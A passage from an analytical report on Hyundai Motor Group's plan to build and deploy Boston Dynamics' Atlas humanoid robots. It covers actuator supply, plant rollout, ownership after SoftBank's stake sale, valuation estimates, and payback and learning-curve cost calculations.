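The two factories' capacities don't obviously match. Mobis's planned 350,000 actuators would be fewer than 12 for each of the 30,000 robots, but Atlas has 56 degrees of freedom. If each degree of freedom needed its own actuator, 30,000 Atlas robots would need 1.68 million, nearly five times what Mobis plans to make.

Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group to Deploy 25,000 "Robot Employees" at Auto Plants* reports that each Atlas will have about ten actuators, while industry officials told The Investor that each would need more than ten. Neither article specifies which joints are counted. Both figures may come from dividing actuator production capacity by robot production capacity, so they are weak evidence of how many actuators Atlas has.

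The hands account for some of the difference, since fingers usually have small motors and Mobis treats robot hands as a separate product. But a typical humanoid also has about six joints in each leg, six or seven in each arm, and a few in its waist and neck. That makes nearly 30 joints without the hands, still more than twice as many as the plan seems to allow.

The table estimates how many Atlas robots the actuator factory could supply under different assumptions.

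| Mobis actuators per Atlas | Where the number comes from | Atlas robots supplied per year | Time to supply 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Press reports | 35,000 | 9 months |
| 12 | Approximate result of dividing the two capacities | 29,000 | 10 months |
| 30 | Typical humanoid without its hands | 11,700 | 2 years 2 months |
| 56 | One for each degree of freedom | 6,250 | 4 years |

Mobis might make only the largest actuators, such as those for the hips and knees, and leave the rest to other suppliers. It might also count a unit that moves two or three joints as one actuator. Or the robot factory might make many robots that don't use Mobis actuators. If each Atlas needs 30 actuators, for example, Mobis could supply actuators for about 12,000 Atlas robots a year, and other models could make up the remaining 18,000.

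The Group could also expand the actuator factory later, as its slides mention. Any of these explanations could be right, and the Group could settle the question by publishing how many Mobis actuators each Atlas uses. Until it does, the actuator factory is not good evidence that the Group will be able to build 30,000 Atlas robots a year.

### The plants after the Metaplant

The January announcement included no step for Atlas in 2029, but Kia said at its 2026 investor day that the robot would reach its West Point plant in the second half of 2029, according to The Next Web's *Kia cuts EV target, confirms electric pickup* (2026). 최 (2026), in *현대차그룹, 철강부터 로봇까지⋯美 밸류체인 완결 나선다*, also lists Hyundai's Alabama plant as a destination after the Metaplant, but gives no date. Hyundai announced a $450 million investment in the Alabama plant in October, but the money is for hybrid engines, new models and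 their production equipment.

West Point will be a better test of the argument for humanoids than the Metaplant, because it is older and less automated. The Group expects data and experience from the Metaplant to help there. If Atlas starts at the Metaplant in early 2028, Kia will have at least 18 months of experience to draw on, but a start in late 2028 could leave less than a year.

Finding work for 25,000 robots will take far more than these three plants. A rough calculation suggests that sequencing alone would not provide enough of it:

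1. A robot that works two eight-hour shifts on 250 days a year works 4,000 hours.
2. At 30 seconds per part, it can pick 480,000 parts in that time.
3. At the same pace, 25,000 robots can pick 12 billion parts a year.
4. Hyundai and Kia together sell roughly seven million cars a year, so the robots could pick about 1,700 parts for every car.

Even if Atlas took a minute per part, the robots could pick more than 850 parts for every car that Hyundai and Kia sell worldwide. Few car plants would need to sequence that many, because many parts are the same on every car and others arrive already joined into larger modules, such as a complete dashboard. The robots would also have to replace nearly every person and machine that does this work now.

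The 25,000 figure therefore probably depends on Atlas learning to do assembly or other factory work. The Group's slides include assembly in the total, but Atlas is not due to begin component assembly until 2030. If assembly starts late, Hyundai and Kia may have useful work for only a fraction of the robots they plan to take.

Muñoz told investors that customers had guaranteed the first 25,000 orders. Those customers appear to be the Group's own carmakers, since the figure matches the orders announced in May. The guarantee helps justify building the factory, but it conflicts with the promise to validate Atlas separately for each process. If Atlas fails some of those tests, the Group will have to delay orders or buy robots before it has suitable work for them.

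### Customers outside the Group

Once the factory reaches full output, it will soon fill the orders from Hyundai and Kia. Industry estimates also link much of the expected fall in Atlas's cost to building more than 50,000 robots, about twice the number ordered for the two companies' plants. Outside sales, or much larger orders from within the Group, are therefore an important part of the plan.

In 2027, Boston Dynamics will start exploring work for Atlas in other industries. IT之家 reports that the company is discussing the robot with existing users of Spot and Stretch, and is considering aerospace, semiconductors, logistics, food and drink, and life sciences. The Group's slides also list energy and construction. Atlas would need separate training and validation for each industry, although skills such as lifting boxes should be useful in several.

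The first tests of Atlas outside the car industry will start in early 2027 at the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, which has not announced an order. A headline in The Korea Daily on 17 November wrongly described the robot as already deployed to a semiconductor factory.

GlobalFoundries is a sensible first partner because it has used Spot at its Vermont factory for more than four years and already knows Boston Dynamics' robots and support. Boston Dynamics has more than 500 customers, and many of them could be willing to try Atlas for the same reason.

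But selling large numbers to them would be much harder than arranging trials. If the factory made 30,000 robots a year, 500 customers would have to take an average of 60 each annually to use them all. GlobalFoundries' Singapore factory, for example, has used just two Spots for inspections. Car plants and warehouses could use more because they have more lifting and sorting to do, but Boston Dynamics has yet to show that any outside customer wants Atlas in such numbers.

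The Group hopes subscriptions will make customers more willing to try its robots. The subscriptions include maintenance, remote monitoring and software updates. NXTmag's *Hyundai Motor Group Unveils Human-Centered AI Robotics Strategy at CES 2026* (2026) lists DHL, Nestlé and Maersk among the companies already using its robots this way. A subscription lets a customer start with a few robots without paying their full price. But it also leaves more of the risk with the Group, which could end up with thousands of returned robots if customers cancelled.

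### How the plan compares with humanoid production so far

The market research firm Omdia estimated that companies worldwide shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The Group's factory could make more than twice as many robots a year at full capacity, although some would not be humanoids. Chinese companies made most of the robots shipped in 2025. Many were smaller and lighter than Atlas and went to researchers, schools and entertainment businesses, while far fewer did regular factory work. In the best-documented car-factory trial that year, at BMW's Spartanburg plant, Figure AI used one robot at a time.

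There is no full-year total for 2026 yet, and companies' targets are a poor substitute. In August 2025, Asia Business Daily reported that Tesla aimed to produce 50,000 humanoids by 2026. But in October 2025, Elon Musk told investors that production of the next version of Optimus would begin only towards the end of 2026, according to Axios. That would be too late to make anything close to 50,000 robots that year.

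The same August 2025 article cites industry insiders who considered 30,000 a year a realistic initial scale for Hyundai's factory. This is a reasonable judgement about manufacturing, since carmakers routinely build far more complicated products in much larger numbers. It is much less certain that 30,000 is a realistic number to sell, because at the time Boston Dynamics had not yet unveiled the version of Atlas it intended to sell, and the research model had not begun sorting roof racks in Georgia.

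## Who owns and controls Boston Dynamics

Hyundai and Kia will buy their Atlas robots from Boston Dynamics, which their own group controls. The company was independent from its founding in 1992 until Google bought it in 2013. Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced in 2017 that it would sell Boston Dynamics to SoftBank. In 2020 SoftBank agreed to sell 80 percent of the company to Hyundai Motor Group, and the sale closed in 2021. The deal valued the whole company at about $1.1 billion, according to *波士顿动力，等来救兵？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

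SoftBank kept the other 20 percent in 2021, but its stake had fallen to 9.65 percent by mid-2026 because Boston Dynamics issued new shares to raise money and the Hyundai side bought them. A fall of that size means the number of shares roughly doubled. For example, if the company had 100 shares in 2021 and issued another 107, SoftBank's 20 shares would go from 20 percent of the total to 9.7 percent.

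The Group's stake grew accordingly. Press reports put it at about 88 percent in January 2026, when the Group announced the Georgia plan, and by June it was just over 90 percent.

Boston Dynamics needed the new money to cover its losses, which came to 1.76 trillion won (about $1.2 billion) from 2021 to 2025, including 528 billion won in 2025. *보스턴다이나믹스 IPO 속도 조절…현대차, 아틀라스 ‘3만대 양산’ 먼저* (송, 2026) reports these figures from Hyundai Glovis's filings.

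### SoftBank's right to sell

The 2020 agreement gave SoftBank a put option, which is the right to sell on terms agreed in advance, on its remaining shares if Boston Dynamics had not listed on an American stock market. Shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell, and the option guaranteed SoftBank a buyer. It was due to expire on 20 July 2026, according to Nam.

In early June, 이데일리 (2026), in *BD, 소뱅 '풋옵션' 시한 임박…현대차그룹, '외부 투자' 가능성 솔솔*, expected the Group to bring in outside investors, even if that reduced its own stake. About a week later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Hyundai to buy SoftBank’s last Boston Dynamics stake for $325m*, cited a newspaper report that SoftBank wanted to use its put option. Group companies then held extraordinary board meetings to discuss buying SoftBank's stake.

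On 16 July, the Group confirmed that SoftBank had exercised the option. The Group's shareholder companies were then obliged to buy, as 설 explains, but they still had to decide how. The Group said it had already been considering a larger investment, but SoftBank chose the timing. The purchase is therefore only weak evidence that the Group had become more confident in Atlas.

The deal closed between July and September. Hyundai Glovis disclosed in its third-quarter filing, published on 17 November, that all the put and call options on Boston Dynamics' common shares had ended during the quarter, Byun reports. The November headlines about full ownership came from that filing, at least six weeks after the shares changed hands.

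### Who "Hyundai" is

HMG Global, Hyundai Glovis and Euisun Chung divided SoftBank's stake. HMG Global is an investment company owned by Hyundai Motor Company, Kia and Hyundai Mobis. Hyundai Glovis, the logistics company, holds its shares directly. Chung, the Group's executive chairman, invests his own money.

| Shareholder | Before the purchase | After the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| HMG Global | 56.4% | 62.5% |
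| Euisun Chung | 22.6% | 25% |
| Hyundai Glovis | 11.25% | 12.5% |
| SoftBank | 9.65% | None |

The figures come from *Hyundai Motor chief to raise Boston Dynamics stake, fueling Nasdaq IPO prospect* (Lee, 2026), which described the division of SoftBank's stake planned in July. Each owner would take a part in proportion to its existing holding. Glovis has since reported a final stake of 12.47 percent, which fits the plan.

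Group companies own three-quarters of Boston Dynamics and the Group's chairman, Chung, owns the rest, so the Group's "full ownership" includes his personal stake. Hyundai Motor Company shares ownership of HMG Global with Kia and Mobis, so its own interest in Boston Dynamics is smaller than HMG Global's 62.5 percent.

### Buying robots from the chairman's company

Chung has a conflict of interest because he leads a group whose carmakers plan to take more than 25,000 Atlas robots, and he personally owns a quarter of the company that will sell them. A high price would be good for Boston Dynamics but bad for the carmakers.

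If Hyundai and Kia overpaid by $10,000 for each of 25,000 robots, Boston Dynamics would receive an extra $250 million. Before tax, Chung's share would be $62.5 million and Glovis's about $31 million. The other $156 million would belong to HMG Global. Mobis would have a claim on some of that $156 million, so the two carmakers would recover only part of the overpayment. Outside shareholders in Hyundai and Kia would bear much of the loss. Losses on any shares Chung holds in the carmakers would reduce his gain.

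The same problem can arise when Boston Dynamics buys parts. Its chief financial officer, Amanda McMaster, said in October that Hyundai Mobis would make Atlas's actuators at cost (Estrada, 2026, *How Boston Dynamics is turning robots into a real business*). This should make Atlas cheaper, but Mobis would give up the profit it could normally expect on the work. Mobis shareholders would get some of the benefit through HMG Global, while Chung would benefit directly through his stake in Boston Dynamics.

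McMaster also said Hyundai had committed to about 50,000 robots across its own and Kia's plants, twice the number of Atlas robots announced in May. Her figure may include other models, such as Spot and Stretch. She said the orders gave her company "planning certainty". How the Group's companies agree on the price matters more as they buy more robots.

Chung also has a good reason to want the robots to work, because he could lose a lot of money if Atlas fails. Lee reports that Chung invested 238.9 billion won in 2021, took part in several later share issues, and planned to spend about 120 billion won on his part of SoftBank's stake. But this investment gives him a reason to prefer Atlas even where a wheeled robot or a fixed arm would be a better purchase for the factory.

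The Group's July statement on the deal did not address this conflict. It called the purchase "a key catalyst for faster decision-making and business execution" and said that the Group and Boston Dynamics would pursue greater synergies. The Group could address the conflict more fully by explaining who negotiates the price of Atlas for the carmakers and whether directors independent of Chung must approve it. Once Boston Dynamics has outside customers, the Group could also show that its own plants pay a similar price to those customers for the same robot and service.

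### Why estimates of its value differ so much

The reported price of SoftBank's stake implies a value for the whole company:

$$\frac{\$325\text{ million}}{0.0965}\approx\$3.4\text{ billion}$$

Glovis's filing can be used to check that valuation. Glovis added 1.08 percentage points to its holding for $34.8 million, or 46.5 billion won, which implies that Boston Dynamics is worth about $3.2 billion. Both valuations are far below what South Korean brokers think the company could be worth.

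| Source of the estimate | Value of the whole company | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai's purchase in 2021 | $1.1 billion | Price of an 80 percent stake |
| SoftBank's sale in 2026 | About $3.4 billion, or 5 trillion won | Price under the put option |
| Market estimate reported by Lee | About 30 trillion won | Not stated |
| KB Securities | 128 trillion won in 2035 | Successful mass production and sales of Atlas |
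| IBK Securities | 141 trillion won in 2030 | Sales of 65,000 robots and revenue of 10.9 trillion won |

Nam reports brokers' estimates of up to 100 trillion won for Boston Dynamics, about 20 times the value implied by SoftBank's sale. The gap is partly because the sale price was set by a contract rather than an auction. SoftBank's original 20 percent was worth about $220 million at the 2021 valuation. If SoftBank bought no more shares, it made about 48 percent in five years, or 8 percent a year. Such a modest return on a robotics company during a boom in humanoids may mean that the contract tied the sale price to the 2021 price, but neither side has published the terms.

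SoftBank's decision to sell is only weak evidence that it doubted the higher estimates of the company's value. At a valuation of 30 trillion won, its stake would have been worth 2.9 trillion, nearly six times what it received. But if it had let its option to sell expire, it would have been left with a small stake in an unlisted company and no guaranteed buyer. The agreement also included call options, which normally give the other side a right to buy. If the Group could have bought the shares at a similar price, SoftBank could not have counted on keeping them until a listing.

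The brokers' figures are forecasts of what Boston Dynamics could be worth if Atlas succeeds. IBK's forecast of 65,000 robots in 2030 includes Spot and Stretch, but it is still more than twice the annual capacity planned for the American factory, so Boston Dynamics would need a larger factory or much more production elsewhere to sell that many. IBK also values the company at 13 times its expected 2030 revenue, so Boston Dynamics could meet the sales forecast and still be worth much less if investors were less optimistic about its growth.

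A value forecast for 2030 is also worth less to someone buying shares in 2026. An investor who wanted a return of 20 percent a year would pay about 68 trillion won for a company certain to be worth 141 trillion four years later. If the investor saw only a one-in-four chance of that value, and expected the company to be worth nothing otherwise, the price would fall to 17 trillion won. Waiting and risk can therefore explain much of the gap. The 17 trillion is still more than three times the value implied by SoftBank's sale, but a more pessimistic investor could easily arrive at 5 trillion.

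### When Boston Dynamics might list its shares

The Group has not set a date for a listing. In July, Lee reported that the market expected one around 2028, when Atlas deployment would be well under way. In September, a senior Group executive said a listing in 2027 was unlikely, according to KSL's *Exclusive-IPO for humanoid robot maker Boston Dynamics unlikely in 2027, executive says* (2026). Boston Dynamics was still unprofitable and had not deployed Atlas at scale. 송 reports that an analyst at Meritz Securities expected a listing in 2029 or 2030.

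Hyundai Motor Company's shares fell 51 percent between 1 June and 15 September, according to BigGo ファイナンス's *韓国のHyundai Motor株価、3カ月で半減…Boston DynamicsのIPOに支障、ロボット収益性に懐疑感* (2026), which partly blamed doubts about Boston Dynamics' listing and the profitability of robots. An analyst quoted in the article also pointed to rising interest rates and weakness in the car business, so the fall does not reflect investors' views of Atlas alone. The article says Atlas's deployment was delayed to 2028, but the Group had given that year since January.

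A later listing would allow time to collect results from the Metaplant, which would give investors better evidence than demonstrations and sales forecasts if Atlas were sorting parts reliably there. Chung has a large personal interest in those results. His quarter of Boston Dynamics is worth about $840 million, or roughly 1.3 trillion won, at the price SoftBank received, and would be worth 25 trillion won if the company were valued at 100 trillion.

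Until it goes public, Boston Dynamics will depend on its owners or new investors for money. If its three shareholders split another loss as large as 2025's in proportion to their stakes, HMG Global would provide about 330 billion won, Chung 132 billion and Glovis 66 billion. The Group's companies can probably afford this for some time, but the cost could rise as Boston Dynamics prepares for mass production.

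### A new chief executive

Robert Playter, who joined Boston Dynamics in 1994 and became chief executive in 2019, announced on 10 February 2026 that he was stepping down. The company said he planned to retire. He wrote in an email to staff that a new leader would bring the experience and energy needed for the next phase (Wessling, 2026, *Boston Dynamics CEO Robert Playter steps down*).

McMaster served as interim chief executive while the board looked for a successor. She told an audience in October that she had reorganised the entire company about two weeks into the job. Other senior people also left. Pearl (2026), in *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout, an Ex-Amazon AI Chief Will Now*, cites a May report by the news site Semafor of a "C-suite exodus". Semafor also reported that Boston Dynamics was making only four Atlas robots a month. The planned American factory would make about 2,500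 robots a month at full capacity.

Rohit Prasad became chief executive on 7 October, according to Reuters' *Boston Dynamics appoints ex-Amazon executive Rohit Prasad as CEO* (2026). He had been Amazon's head scientist for artificial general intelligence and for its voice assistant, Alexa. The Pioneer's *Indian-origin AI executive Rohit Prasad named Boston Dynamics CEO* (2026) adds that he spent 12 years at Amazon, where he helped turn Alexa from a research project into a service used in hundreds of millions of homes. He is due to join Boston Dynamics' board, subject to approval.

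Prasad's background is mainly in AI rather than robotics, as Pearl points out. This suits a company that wants Atlas to learn new tasks quickly. He has less obvious experience with the mechanical problems that could interrupt a humanoid's work in a factory, such as worn joints or damaged hands, so he will rely on the engineers who know the robot. He took over little more than a year before 2028, after much of the preparation for the Metaplant had begun.

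### What full ownership changes for 2028

Full ownership probably makes little difference to the Metaplant timetable. The Group has controlled Boston Dynamics since 2021 and made its main plans for Atlas while SoftBank was still a shareholder. Industry insiders told Byun that the Group could now invest and coordinate its companies faster, with little need to consider an outside shareholder's demands. That is plausible, but there is no public evidence that SoftBank was delaying Atlas.

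Unlike the earlier share issues, the purchase also brought no new money into Boston Dynamics, because the $325 million went to SoftBank for existing shares. The owners would have to invest again to pay for more robots, engineers or tests.

They could still bring in outside investors later, as 이데일리 expected in June. This would end full ownership, but it would help pay for Atlas and value Boston Dynamics at a price a new investor was willing to pay. Such investors would also have reason to examine the company's contracts with Hyundai, Kia and Mobis, since much of its early revenue will depend on those contracts.

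## Whether the robots would pay for themselves

Hyundai and Kia will be Atlas's first large customers, so the plan makes financial sense for them only if each robot saves more than it costs to buy and run. Hyundai Motor Group gave no price in January. Brokers, banks and journalists have since supplied most of the numbers, and they don't always mean the same thing by "cost".

### The Group's case for Atlas

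Managers told reporters at CES that they wanted better safety, quality and reliability at lower production costs (George, 2026, *Hyundai's Robot Bet Raises A Big Question*). Jaehoon Chang, the Group's vice chair, expected cars to be more consistent because human error could affect fewer steps. Injuries should also fall if Atlas takes over the heaviest lifting. Both improvements would save a factory money, but the Group has not estimated how much.

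The rest of the case depends on scale. The Group expects its own plants to need tens of thousands of Atlas robots, so it could build them in volume before winning any outside customers. Larger volumes should make each robot cheaper, and data from work in real factories should make the robots better. The Group could then sell or rent them to other industries. In its January announcement, it forecast that humanoids would become the largest part of the physical AI market.

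That market is still small. Kyobo Research Center (2026), part of a South Korean securities firm, expects the whole robotics market to grow from $44.9 billion in 2024 to $110.7 billion in 2030. If the Group sold 30,000 robots a year at $130,000 each, it would take in $3.9 billion, or about 3.5 percent of the 2030 total. The Star's *Rise of the robots pits Hyundai’s Atlas against Musk’s Optimus* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg article, cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of $5 trillion by 2050, but that is too distant to help much in deciding what to buy for 2028.

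Juncheul Jung, Hyundai's head of manufacturing, also told reporters that labour makes up only about 5 to 10 percent of manufacturing costs, and that robots would not have a large effect on customers. Shin (2026) reports in *'100 Million' Possible Once Atlas Mass Production Begins in Earnest* that Goldman Sachs estimates sequencing employs about 10 percent of the 90,000 manufacturing workers at Hyundai and Kia. If sequencing accounts for a similar share of labour costs, robots that did all of it at no cost would cut the cost of making a car by 1 percent at most.

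A Samsung Securities analyst said in Daum's *AI gets physical* that robots could let a car plant run around the clock, raise its output from 300,000 to 500,000 cars a year, and cut manufacturing costs from about 80 percent of a car's price to as little as 44 percent. But even if the plant's total costs did not rise, spreading them over 500,000 cars would only bring the figure down to 48 percent. Total costs would rise, because every extra car needs its own steel, battery and seats. Hyundai also plans to run the Metaplant around the clock by 2028 with three shifts of workers, so it does not need humanoids to get the benefit of longer hours.

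### What the $26 billion covers

Reports on Atlas often mention the $26 billion that the Group will invest in the United States from 2025 to 2028, but only part of it is for robots. Euisun Chung, the Group's executive chairman, said in April that the money would go into software-based manufacturing at the Metaplant and into AI, autonomous driving and robotics, according to Financial News' *Chung Eui-sun* (2026). The January announcement includes the robot factory in the plan, but neither source gives a separate sum for robots. If the factory costs $5 billion, as Asia Business Daily reported, it will take about a fifth of the total.

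The Group also has to recover the factory's cost from the robots it makes. If the factory made 30,000 robots a year for ten years, each would have to cover about $17,000 of the $5 billion. If it made only the 25,000 planned for Hyundai and Kia, each would have to cover $200,000, more than the robot's expected price. It is unclear from the published estimates of Atlas's cost whether they include any of the factory's cost.

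### Where the cost figures come from

The best-sourced price comes from Esther Yim, an analyst at Samsung Securities. She told Bloomberg that Boston Dynamics had briefed analysts at CES on an initial price of $130,000 to $140,000, which would let buyers earn their money back within two years. She added that the price could fall by up to half once production passed 10,000 robots.

Other reports use almost the same numbers for the cost of building the robot. Asia Business Daily puts it at $140,000 early in mass production and $30,000 once production exceeds 50,000 robots, without naming a source. The Investor reports a similar fall, citing "industry estimates". Both articles were about the Group's investor event in May, but the numbers are not in the Group's slides. The Korean Car Blog's *Hyundai vs. Tesla* (2026) had already given them in February, citing the South Korean newspaper ETNews,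 along with an estimate of about $20,000 at 150,000 robots.

If Atlas costs $140,000 to build and sells for $140,000, Boston Dynamics will make no profit on it. The company may be willing to accept that at first, or someone may have mistaken a price for a cost. Goldman Sachs's estimate makes a mistake seem more likely. Shin reports that the bank puts Atlas's parts at $74,850 and its initial price at about $120,000, which would leave roughly $45,000 for assembly, overheads and profit. Goldman expects the price to fall to about $70,000 as production grows. That is less than the parts cost now, so the bank must expect the parts to become cheaper too.

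In July, Carscoops' *Hyundai Now Fully Owns The Robot Maker* put Atlas's cost at $130,000 and reported that Hyundai believes the robot will pay for itself in two years. Two weaker sources trace the $130,000 to public bodies. Live in the Future's blog post *$5.07 an Hour* credits a South Korean government research institute, citing The Wall Street Journal, while the pricing website ThePricer credits an Export-Import Bank forecast. Both may be describing the same estimate. Notebookcheck, a technology site, says the cost could fall to $130,000 by 2030, which would mean the first robots cost more.

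In its investor slides from May, Hyundai Motor Group described Boston Dynamics' existing customers as "Averaging 2 year ROI payback", where ROI means return on investment. Those customers use Spot and Stretch, not Atlas. For chipmakers, the slides list savings from fewer breakdowns, less downtime and lower energy use. Spot can save a customer a lot of money by finding one fault early. Atlas will have to pay for itself mainly by doing work that people do now, so the results for Spot are a poor guide to whether Atlas would.

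### How long one Atlas would take to earn back its cost

The payback period is the price of the robot divided by the money it saves each year:

$$T=\frac{C}{L\times s\times h-R}$$

- $T$ is the payback period in years.
- $C$ is the price of the robot.
- $L$ is the yearly cost of one worker, including benefits.
- $s$ is the robot's output in a shift as a share of a worker's.
- $h$ is the number of shifts the robot works each day.
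- $R$ is the yearly cost of running the robot.

The only wage figure available for the Metaplant is an average of $58,105 a year for production workers, which the blog Live in the Future attributes to MotorTrend magazine. The blog estimates that benefits and overheads raise this to about $75,500. The wage works out at $28 an hour, which is believable because it falls near the middle of the $20 to $38 range that James Hong, an analyst at Macquarie, gave Bloomberg for car plants, though official figures would be better.

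The running cost is harder to estimate. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026) puts the cost of maintaining a humanoid such as Atlas at up to 14 million won ($9,500) a year. The factory also has to pay for electricity, software and the people who help when the robot gets stuck. If a worker spent 25 minutes of every shift helping one robot, that would cost about $7,800 a year over two shifts. A reasonable guess for the total is $20,000 a year.

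Suppose Atlas costs $130,000, works two shifts and does 60 percent as much as a worker who costs $75,000:

$$T=\frac{130{,}000}{75{,}000\times0.6\times2-20{,}000}\approx1.9\text{ years}$$

This fits the two-year claim, but the 60 percent is only an assumption. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Saving per year | Payback period |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $70,000 | 1.9 years |
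| Atlas does 30% of a worker's output | $25,000 | 5.2 years |
| Atlas does 100% of a worker's output | $130,000 | 1.0 year |
| Atlas works one shift | $25,000 | 5.2 years |
| Atlas works three shifts | $115,000 | 1.1 years |
| A worker costs $101,900 | $102,300 | 1.3 years |
| Running costs double to $40,000 | $50,000 | 2.6 years |
| Atlas costs $70,000 | $70,000 | 1.0 year |

The higher labour cost is the national average for workers in manufacturing, construction and similar industries, a figure that Live in the Future attributes to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

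Although halving the price of Atlas would halve the payback period, halving the robot's output would nearly triple it, because the robot would still cost as much to run. Halving the number of shifts or the cost of labour would have the same effect as halving output. But the Group knows what its workers cost and can choose how many shifts to run. It doesn't yet know how much work Atlas will do, so output is the most important figure in the calculation.

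On two shifts, Atlas would need to produce about 57 percent of a worker's output to pay for itself in two years. Below 13 percent, it would not cover its running costs. On one shift, it would have to produce 13 percent more than a worker to pay for itself in two years. The Metaplant was still running a single shift in June 2026, so adding second and third shifts matters to the case for Atlas as well as to car production.

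Some published calculations are more favourable because they omit costs. AI CERTs, a training company, reports that Samsung Securities compared the robot with one worker costing $80,000 a year. Dividing $130,000 by $80,000 gives a payback period of 1.6 years, but this assumes that Atlas does everything the worker did and costs nothing to run. It also omits integration, downtime and financing, as ThePricer points out. In the example above, spending $50,000 per robot to connect Atlas to the factory's systems and rearrange the work area would lengthen the payback period from 1.9 years to 2.6.

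Estimates of the cost per hour have a similar problem. Hong calculated that Atlas would cost about $5.10 an hour to operate if its price fell to $100,000. The purchase alone would cost $5 an hour for a robot that worked 4,000 hours a year for five years, so he may have counted little else. Over the same working life, a $130,000 Atlas with running costs of $20,000 a year would cost $11.50 an hour. If it worked at 60 percent of a person's pace, the work a person does in an hour would cost $19, about half the $37.50 that the worker costs. At 30 percent, it would cost $38, slightly more than the worker.

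Minevich (2026) says in *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* that the future of a market worth trillions of dollars depends on the answer. Atlas could end up costing close to either amount. It would cost $2 an hour if it sold for $30,000, worked 8,000 hours a year for five years and cost $10,000 a year to run. Nobody has shown that a humanoid can work those hours for five years.

### How quickly the cost could fall

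The expected fall from $140,000 to $30,000 implies a steep learning curve. On a learning curve, the cost of making something falls by a fixed share each time the total number made doubles. Workers find faster methods, engineers simplify the design, and suppliers charge less for larger orders. The formula is

$$C_n=C_0(1-r)^d,\qquad d=\log_2\!\left(\frac{n}{n_0}\right)$$

Here $C_0$ is the cost of a robot when the factory has made $n_0$ of them, $C_n$ is the cost when it has made $n$, $d$ is the number of doublings in between, and $r$ is the share by which the cost falls at each doubling. Solving for $r$ gives

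$$r=1-\left(\frac{C_n}{C_0}\right)^{1/d}$$

The published estimates don't include the number of robots Boston Dynamics will have made when the cost per robot is $140,000. If it is 1,000, the total has to double 5.6 times to reach 50,000, and the cost has to fall by 24 percent with each doubling. The table shows how much the starting number matters.

| Robots made when the cost is $140,000 | Doublings to reach 50,000 | Fall needed at each doubling |
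|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.0 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 5.6 | 24% |
| 5,000 | 3.3 | 37% |

The first row is about a year's production at the rate Semafor reported. But the $140,000 figure applies to early mass production, so 1,000 is a more sensible starting point.

A fall of 24 percent per doubling would be fast but not unheard of. The American engineer Theodore Wright found in 1936 that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20 percent with each doubling. Solar panels and lithium-ion batteries have become cheaper at roughly the same rate. Ford's Model T, which is closer to Atlas because it had many moving parts, fell in price by about 15 percent per doubling. If each robot costs $140,000 at 1,000 robots, a 20 percent rate would bring the cost to about $40,000 at 50,000 robots, and a 15 percent rate would bring it to about $56,000.

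ETNews's third estimate, $20,000 per robot at 150,000 robots, implies that the cost falls 23 percent each time the number of robots doubles after the first 50,000. All three of its estimates fit a single curve that starts at about 800 robots, so whoever produced them may have used a learning curve instead of adding up the likely cost of the parts.

An estimate based on the robot's parts is less optimistic. According to Notebookcheck, Hyundai plans to cut the price of joints and actuators by 70 percent by 2030. If actuators make up 60 percent of the cost of a $140,000 robot, this would save about $59,000 and leave a cost of $81,000, fairly close to Goldman's long-term price. To reach $30,000, the Group would also have to cut the cost of everything else from $56,000 to less than $5,000. That will be hard, because Atlas also needs batteries, cameras and computer chips. Other industries already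 buy these in huge numbers, so even 50,000 robots would add little to their total production.

Estrada reported that Hyundai Mobis will supply the actuators at cost. That lowers the price Boston Dynamics pays, but not the cost of producing them. Reducing the production cost will take a simpler design and an efficient factory.

Atlas's price doesn't have to fall to $30,000 for the robot to be worthwhile in Georgia, though. At $56,000, it would earn back its price in about ten months in the main example, and in 2.2 years if it produced only 30 percent of a worker's output. A lower price would make the plan much less dependent on how well Atlas performs. But the first robots will probably be the most expensive, and they will start work when their software has had the least use in a factory.

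### What 25,000 robots would cost

Hyundai's 25,000 robots would cost $3.5 billion at $140,000 each, or $750 million at $30,000 each. The lower total is unrealistic for this order because the cost is estimated to reach $30,000 only after 50,000 robots have been built. If the first 1,000 cost $140,000 each and the cost then fell 24 percent with each doubling of total production, all 25,000 would cost about $1.5 billion to build, an average of $61,000 each.

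If every robot saved $70,000 a year, as in the main example, the fleet would save $1.75 billion a year. If each robot produced 30 percent of a worker's output, the fleet would save $625 million. These sums use Georgia wages. Savings would be lower at Hyundai and Kia factories in countries where labour is much cheaper, which gives the Group a good financial reason to start in the United States. At a plant where a worker costs $20,000 a year, the same $130,000 robot working two shifts at 60 percent of a worker's output would save only $4,000 a year and take more than 32 years to pay for itself.

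These savings also depend on the robots having enough work, which sequencing alone would not provide. Goldman estimates that about 9,000 people at Hyundai and Kia do sequencing. If each robot worked two shifts at 60 percent output, it would replace 1.2 of them, so 7,500 robots could do all the sequencing and the other 17,500 would be idle.

The Group can help bring down the cost of Atlas by ordering early for its own plants, and it can spread the benefit across its companies. New machines are often adopted slowly because buyers wait for them to get cheaper, but if every buyer waits, Boston Dynamics will not make enough robots for the cost to fall. If the roughly 50,000 robots that Estrada reported were all Atlas, they would match the volume at which the cost is supposed to reach $30,000. The carmakers that buy the first robots will fund much of this reduction in cost, and outside customers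 that buy later will benefit from it.

### Renting robots to other companies

In January, the Group said its robots-as-a-service (RaaS) subscriptions would give outside customers an "immediate" return, but it has not published a fee. To recover $130,000 over five years and cover running costs of $20,000 a year, it would have to charge about $46,000 a year, or $3,800 a month, before interest or profit. In the main example, the robot would do $90,000 worth of work a year, so the customer would be $44,000 a year better off. At 30 percent output, the work would be worth $45,000, and the customer would lose $1,000 a year and probably cancel.

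If a customer cancelled after one year, the Group would have a used robot and $104,000 still to recover. It could rent the robot to someone else, but might have to train it for a new job first. Subscriptions therefore give Boston Dynamics a stronger reason to keep improving robots after delivery, but they don't make Atlas more profitable.

Atlas subscriptions also require a lot of money up front. Building 5,000 robots at $140,000 each would cost $700 million, while the fees would bring in $230 million in the first year. George reports that Robert Playter, then Boston Dynamics' chief executive, expected total revenue of about $100 million for 2026. Even a modest number of subscriptions could therefore more than triple the company's revenue while increasing its need for cash from its owners.

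### Cheaper rivals and other objections

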